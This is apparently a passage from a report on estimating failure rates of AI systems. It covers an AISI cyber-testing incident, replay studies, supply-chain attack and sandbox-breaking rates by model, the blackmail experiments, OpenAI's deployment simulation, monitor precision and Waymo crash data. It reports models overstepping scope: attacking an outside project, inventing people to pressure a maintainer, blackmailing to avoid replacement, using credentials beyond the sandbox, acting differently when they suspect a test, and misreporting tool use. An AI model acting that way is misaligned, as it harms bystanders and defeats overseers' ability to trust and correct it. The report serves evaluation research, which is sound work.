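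Other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, but the same people appear in all of them, so these are far from 21 separate pieces of evidence. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after the trial, so it is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as a finding. Their summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is a little too confident, because the interval includes a 2.6-fold increase.

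The result is also weaker evidence now than it was at first. The participants mostly used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the paper appeared six months after the laboratory work ended. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

### Which people to test

Hong and colleagues caution that their trial may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. Their participants were mostly undergraduates who had taken a four-hour course in using AI. Some barely used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Those who used AI more were not clearly more successful, which may mean that the models could provide little help or that few participants knew how to elicit it.

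An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose AI makes no difference to 98 novices in 100 but raises the other two from a 5% chance of success to 50%. The average rises by only 0.9 percentage points, and a group of 77 would include one or two such people. So small an average gain would be disappointing in a product meant to teach biology, but if the novices were trying to build a weapon that could kill thousands, the effect on those two would matter more than the average.

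Testers shouldn't necessarily study the most capable user they can find. An expert who could already make the virus would save time by using AI but gain no new ability, so a demonstration by that expert would be weak evidence of what AI had added. The more worrying people are those who want to cause harm, will persist for months and would narrowly fail without AI. Testers can't recruit them for a trial, but junior biologists, or novices with weeks of practice at using AI, would be closer substitutes than volunteers fresh from a short course.

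Average novices are still the right population to test for harms that very many people might attempt. If 10,000 people tried something at which 1% succeed unaided, multiplying that rate by 1.42 would add about 42 successes, even if no individual's chances changed much.

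## Misaligned actions: from one incident to a frequency

Unlike dangerous-capability tests, tests for *misaligned actions* look for harmful things a model does without being asked, such as attacking a bystander's computer to finish a task. These tests are meant to measure *propensity*, which is how readily a model does something unprompted in a given kind of situation. The measured rate for the same model can range from almost 0% to 100%, depending on which situations the tester includes.

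### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by having seven models attempt a hacking challenge on them. The models had internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off, as was usual in AISI's cyber tests. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an unrelated public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

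UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs. Sol therefore did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other models did so in none of their 44.

The overall rate, 10 in 122 or 8%, is not very useful because it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Mythos 5's rate is 21%, with an exact 95% interval of 10% to 36%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, and they were not fully so. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. A run could therefore go wrong partly because an earlier one had. The 19 actions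 are even less independent, since most came from one sustained line of activity.

The task was also partly broken. Some instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. Impossible tasks may push a model towards breaking rules, though AISI notes that some runs went wrong even when a permitted solution was available. The 21% therefore describes an accidental mixture of sound and faulty tasks. AISI concluded that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

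A larger denominator doesn't necessarily make a failure rate more informative. After four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cyber tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is one in 120 million transcripts, but a model can't attack an outside system without internet access, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts, about 2%, showed enough sign of access for a closer look. The useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had both the means to attack an outsider and some reason to, and Anthropic's search didn't count those.

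### Replaying one decision

In October, UK AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The experiments appear in full in a longer report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the worst run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.

Järviniemi and colleagues could do this because agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. They took the summary from that moment and removed wording such as "persona", which wrongly presented real people as simulated. They then let a model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system invented its tools' responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

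The researchers varied how much the summary revealed about the target. They added as many as 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels. Mythos 5's attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run, so its chance of stopping was at most 11% by the zero-failure bound. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an interval from 3% to 31%).

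In separate runs, researchers stopped at the same point and questioned the model. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A safety test of such questions would have given a reassuring result for a situation where the model attacked every time.

It would still be wrong to conclude that Mythos 5 attacks strangers in 100% of cyber tests. By the time the replay starts, the model has failed by permitted means, chosen a target and prepared its code. For this particular attack,

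P(attack) = P(run reaches this point) × P(model continues from this point)

and the replay estimates only the second factor. If one run in 40 gets this far, a replay rate of 100% corresponds to an attack in 2.5% of runs.

The condition is even stranger for the other models, because the replay starts them in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had half finished. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever launch such an attack when they start from an earlier point.

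### A hundred scenarios instead of one

AISI had already built a broader test to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 100 scenarios about a difficult hacking challenge. Earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on. Everything was simulated, and the developers' cyber filters were off. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

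Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models on this test. The last column gives the main reason in each model's written reasoning when it did not complete the attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
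| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

(Astra's rise from 29% to 32% between the two reports is well within chance.)

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Even for Opus 5.5, 300 runs without an attack give an upper bound of 1% only if the runs are independent. Each scenario was run three times, and if the repeats added no information, the bound would be 3%. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs hit a limit on text length before the test ended.

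A hundred scenarios cover more situations than one replay, but they aren't a random sample of what a model encounters in use. Souly and colleagues' instructions for writing them included guidance on which kinds of scenario were likely to elicit the behaviour, so the 60% is an average over situations that one program generated for that purpose. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all eight faced the same scenarios, though a different set might rank them differently.

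Small changes to a scenario can also greatly change the failure rate. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added one line to its instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Which rate is closer to Astra's in real use depends on how carefully users write instructions and whether anyone is there to answer its questions. Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs on these scenarios, and an automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs. A person who answered "no" would presumably have lowered the attack rate.

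Anthropic's November 2026 tests measured a milder kind of overstepping, in which a model uses credentials or files from outside its sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from other systems. The tests deliberately weakened the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5 overstepped in this way in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop from 39% is large enough to matter whatever the details, but the gap between 3.3% and 3.1% is not worth interpreting, because a tester would need about 120,000 scenarios per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

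Opus 5.5 has a rate of 0% in one set of scenarios and 3.3% in another, and Mythos 5 has rates of 60% and 39%. Each percentage depends on the model, the set of scenarios and what counts as a misaligned action, so neither model has a single "misalignment rate" for these tests to estimate.

### When the model suspects a test

A test rate is a poor forecast if the model behaves differently because it has noticed the test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely because it expects nobody to get hurt, which would make the rate too high. If it instead recognises that its own conduct is being tested, it may hold back, which would make the rate too low.

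Both seem to have contributed. In 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the rest, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would do the same on a real network. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked far less, mentioned one much more often.

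The fall in attack rate from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 could reflect better conduct, better detection of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. AISI's position seems the better reading of these data, since the attack rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

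Some arithmetic shows how much could be at stake. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Then

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not)

If a model suspects a test in 80% of runs and never misbehaves in those, an overall misbehaviour rate of 3% means a rate of 15% in the remaining runs. Suspicion also weakens a clean result. If Opus 5.5 had been suspicious in 80% of its 300 runs, only 60 would show how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound on that rate would rise from 1% to about 5%.

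In practice, nobody knows *s* very well. Testers mostly infer it from the model's written reasoning, but a model may notice something without writing it down. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question may have suggested the idea. The count from its reasoning was 2%, and nobody knows how complete that count is. Suspicious runs may also differ from the others in ways that affect conduct, for instance by containing cruder simulations. The sandbox results have the same weakness. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

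Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding runs in which the model said its surroundings were simulated. Their best argument is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while it was attacking them. Its reasons were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project was staged, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification across the models, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If a model adopts that belief because it removes an obstacle to finishing the task, it may do so in real work as well, and discarding those runs would exclude the failures that matter most.

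The argument is weaker for Astra, which was sometimes right about flaws in the simulation. But it also saw flaws that weren't there, once miscounting a 64-character string as 63 and concluding that it was synthetic. Reporting the rate with and without such runs would at least let readers see how much the rate depends on them.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Researchers were arguing well before the July incident about whether demonstrations of misbehaviour were good science. In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, published *Lessons from a Chimp*. It compared research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want) with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had collected striking anecdotes of apparent conversation. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found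 that many of Nim's signs repeated what his teachers had just signed.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in work on scheming. They objected to its reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, and contrived scenarios that may steer a model towards the behaviour the researchers then report. They also objected to describing the results in terms of human motives.

The usual defence of such demonstrations is Mook's argument that they need only show that something can happen. This defence is good but limited. Headlines about such work tend to quote a percentage, and readers can easily mistake a high percentage for how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

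Anthropic's blackmail experiments, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues described in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), are the best-known case. A model managing email at an invented company learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then a leading model, resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. The exact interval for that rate is 90% to 99%, but it applies only to this scenario. As evidence of how often office assistants blackmail people, the sample is a single situation repeated 100 times. In the notation used earlier for prompts, the experiment estimates *f(t)*, the chance of failure in situation *t*, but doesn't estimate *Q(t)*, how often that situation arises. The 96% rate therefore makes the existence proof very easy to reproduce without showing how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues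 acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm.

The same experiments also provide an early measurement of how suspicion biases the results. In a version where Claude Opus 4 could say whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. The gap is hard to dismiss, but it isn't a clean estimate of the effect of suspicion, because the runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

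Claims about why a model did something need controls, even when the goal is only to show that the behavior is possible. The claim that a model sent a blackmail message needs no control group, but the claim that it did so because it was about to be replaced needs one, since the model might have done the same without the threat. Lynch and colleagues ran that comparison and found that the models almost never resorted to blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. AISI's replays also provide such controls by changing the summary and keeping the rest of the situation fixed.

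The July incident counters the complaint about contrivance in a way no designed experiment could, because AISI was trying to measure hacking ability, nobody had written a scenario to tempt a model into deceiving a stranger, and the stranger was real. It is much weaker evidence for claims about motive. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have favoured models whose conclusions happen to let them finish the task. They describe their evidence for that cause as relatively indirect, because they lack information about how the model was trained.

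## Measuring failures in real use

The blackmail and supply-chain tests measured how models behave in situations written by researchers or other models. People who use a chatbot at work would learn more from how often it fails in conversations like theirs. A developer can estimate that failure rate after release by grading a random sample of real conversations, but has to forecast it before release because no customer has talked to the new model yet.

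### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI makes these forecasts by *deployment simulation*, the method behind its harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
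2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the finished product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Freeze the instructions for the graders, the language models that decide whether a reply contains a given failure. The share of replies they flag is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

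Sampling conversations from real use accounts for *Q(t)*, how common each prompt is, because prompts appear in the sample at the same rate as they do in use.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise and conversations with file attachments. For the main study, they also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the API, through which other companies build on its models. The forecasts therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. People who intend harm may be less common in that part, because they have more reason than most users to opt out of sharing their data.

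Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't test whether the graders are accurate. If a grader misses half of all failures, it will probably miss about half both times, so the forecast could match the measured outcome exactly even though both are half the true failure rate.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They first checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 comparisons where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

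Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and so couldn't show a change. The 92% figure also excludes small changes, and nobody knows before release which changes will be small. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The forecast rates were also generally close to the real ones. Across 60 combinations of failure and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5.

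That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are always far more common than others. Assuming that each rate will be the same as the previous model's also gives a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The table shows five of the 20 failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

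| Failure | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict failure rates more accurately than the previous model's rates did, but the data didn't support it. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 failures, but its overall score was slightly worse. It came closer for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. The simulation had a small lead in an earlier version of the analysis, but lost it when the team corrected a copying error that had put the previous rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of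 267.7. Neither the lead nor the later deficit was statistically significant.

Fabricated facts contributed most to the deficit, but the forecast with the largest proportional error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. At a million replies a day, a developer expecting 17 cases would have had 352. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error for any failure would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, a developer can't confirm that its copy is good enough until it has real traffic to compare it with.

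The team also registered some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model was in use. It registered a first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April. Nobody on the team had looked at the real results by then, so hindsight could not have shaped the forecasts.

### Failures that nobody was tracking

A random sample of replies can reveal kinds of failure that no test was designed to find. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running the search then. Williams and colleagues know of no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

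After GPT-5.4's release, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%) or more. A failure that common would be expected about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers chose such a small chance to allow for up to ten new kinds at once.

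The calculation assumes that the search notices any new kind of failure that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is a single positive control, which showed that the search would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common failure. Even if the assumption holds, a failure just below the threshold could happen about 28 times a day in a service that sends a million replies a day. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming and targeted tests are still needed for those.

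### Suspicion, tools and changing habits

Real conversations make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests. There should therefore be less uncertainty here than in the sabotage and supply-chain tests about whether the model suspected it was being tested.

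Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents. At first, a model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the simulator got the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

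The simulation also can't show how users will respond to the new model. It replaces only one reply, so it misses what happens when a user presses harder after a refusal. Preliminary experiments with several turns didn't improve the estimates. Users' habits also change over time. For a typical failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed other parts of the product during those weeks, so the variation isn't all due to users. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

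### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

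The WildChat estimates were within a factor of about three on average, with a correlation of 0.65. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified the model with the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but shouldn't rely on it to choose between two similar models.

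The method worked worst for failures linked to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For six such categories, the raw errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the errors for concealed uncertainty.

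Sheahan and Carroll then applied the method to 15 models from four companies. Their ranking matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. They point out that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. They could check WildChat only against OpenAI's traffic, so nobody knows how well it predicts failure rates for the other companies' customers.

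### When most alarms are false

Developers also run monitors on live traffic to flag conversations that seem to contain a failure. A monitor can be very accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a failure, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so about 92% of its 1,090 flags would be false.

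The developer may not expect this after testing the monitor, because in a test set where half the conversations are failures, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) explains that the share of flags that are correct depends on how common failures are in the traffic, so it doesn't carry over from one set of conversations to another. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates how selective a flag must be to be right at least half the time. If 1 case in 100 is positive, the tool must flag positive cases at 99 times the rate of negative ones. At 1 in 10,000, the required ratio is 9,999, but the ratio for the monitor in the example is only 900. To reach 9,999 while still catching 90% of failures, the monitor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.009%.

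How much this matters depends on what the flags are for. They are excellent for finding failures to repair, because reading the 1,090 flagged conversations turns up 90 failures, while reading the same number at random would probably turn up none. But the share of conversations flagged is almost 11 times the actual failure rate, so it is a poor estimate of that rate. And if the monitor blocks whatever it flags, it will interrupt 11 harmless conversations for every failure it stops.

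### Recovering the true rate

The correction given earlier for jailbreak judges also works for monitors. The developer subtracts the false positive rate from the share of conversations flagged, then divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example this gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, the correct answer. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in the false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the developer thought that rate was 0.105%, the estimate would fall by more than half, and at 0.11% it would be negative. Checking the monitor on 10,000 harmless conversations would produce about ten false alarms, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

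*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, reasonably sets negative estimates to zero. When a developer gets a zero this way, false alarms could account for all the flags, but some failures may still have occurred.

The correction is also unstable if the monitor flags failures barely more often than harmless conversations, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply in that case. If a weak monitor flags nothing, no formula can recover the failure rate from its output. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a monitor for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of known kinds of defect and reported none in one set of conversations.

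Checking a sample of flags by hand is usually better than estimating the false positive rate separately. If people read 1,000 of the 1,090 flags in the example, they will find about 83 real failures. The monitor flagged 0.109% of conversations and 8.3% of those flags were correct, so it caught failures in 0.009% of conversations. Dividing by the 90% of failures that it catches again gives a failure rate of 0.01%, now with a standard error of about a tenth of the estimate.

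This still depends on the monitor's 90% catch rate, which is hard to measure. A developer needs known failures to see how many the monitor catches, and a random sample of a million conversations contains only 100 failures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty in judging such tools when violations are rare. Developers can plant failures or collect old ones, but a monitor may catch those more easily than new ones.

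Pinterest has dealt with these problems every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that violates its policies. It samples risky content more heavily, uses weights to correct for this, and has a language model label the sample. Pinterest doesn't correct the estimate for labelling errors until the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. When violations are rare, labelling errors mostly push the estimate up, so staff treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the sample and experts have checked the most influential cases.

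By that rule of thumb, some of OpenAI's figures may need correcting. The measured rate for extremism with GPT-5.4 was 4.6 per 100,000 replies, which would need correcting unless the grader wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 in 200,000 harmless replies. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated, but report the uncorrected rates.

### Reports without a denominator

Developers also learn about failures from users' complaints, and the public learns about them from news stories and *incident databases*, which collect reported failures of many AI systems. These sources are good at turning up failures that no grader was looking for. A report with enough detail to reproduce the failure can become an existence proof. But reports rarely reveal a rate, because

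number of reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

and usually only the number of reports is public. If reports double in six months, the system may be failing twice as often, or twice as many people may be using it, or a news story may have prompted more of them to complain. A database with 100 entries for one chatbot and ten for another could simply reflect a tenfold difference in customers.

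Even a developer that knows the number of uses doesn't know what share of failures users report, and that share varies between kinds of failure. People readily report a chatbot that insults them. They can't easily report calculator hacking, since the model behaves as though it had searched, and someone who gets forbidden help with a crime doesn't want to report it. Dobi and colleagues likewise note that some Pinterest users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. Across Pinterest's policies, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to harmful content. A developer that judged its repairs by the number of complaints could therefore focus on failures that annoy people and neglect those that users don't notice or don't want to report.

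### Driverless cars: a crash rate and a freeway ban

Driverless cars provide both existence proofs and failure rates in unusual detail. American operators have to report their crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive, so readers can calculate its crash rate. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate.

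Waymo partly estimated the human figure, adjusting it for where its cars drive and for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. The conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment for unreported crashes, since the reduction would be about 74% without it. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favoured Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) says the study covered police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, and that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin.

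In November 2026 California banned the same cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, described in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time that year Waymo had to halt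 freeway rides in California.

The low crash rate and the ban are compatible. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't show how safe the cars are on a freeway. It also counts injury crashes, so it doesn't capture a car driving through a work zone without hitting anyone. A failure rate for this problem would divide the number of failures by the number of construction closures the cars encountered.

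Without that denominator, the incidents don't show that Waymo's cars enter closures more often than people do, but a few events are enough to show that the earlier corrective measures hadn't eliminated the problem. The three cars on Route 101 shouldn't count as three independent failures, because cars running the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure. That is a reason to worry about a large fleet even when its average failure rate is low.

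### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. They used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the driving would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
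| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row applies the rule of three to miles instead of prompts. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

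Ten years later, Waymo's 271 million miles are more than enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, because injury crashes are fairly common and the difference is large. They are far too few to measure its death rate. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the standard in the first row. Waymo's data show a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which makes a lower death rate likely, but they don't measure deaths separately.

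The table assumes no knowledge except the miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, one of the researchers who later revisited the problem objects that nobody would build an autonomous car without extensive precautions, and proposes calculating how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim. This can reduce the miles needed, as prior knowledge did for the radiologists' contrast agent, if the earlier evidence is good and concerns the same conditions. Waymo's record on city streets is a reasonable basis for expecting few crashes on similar streets in a new city, but it is much weaker evidence about how the cars will respond to a closed lane on a freeway.

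## How safety cases and rules weigh the two kinds of evidence

California let Waymo's cars stay on city streets, where they had a low crash rate, and barred them from freeways after a few specific failures. AI developers make similar decisions about whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. A developer can justify such a decision with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use.

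*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind would argue that a model is safe from misuse. If the model can't do the tasks in the dangerous-capability tests, the developer can argue that it couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. If it can do them, testers have to attack the safeguards, and the developer has to argue that the safeguards would hold well enough. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but concede that nobody yet knows how to convert that difficulty into an overall risk.

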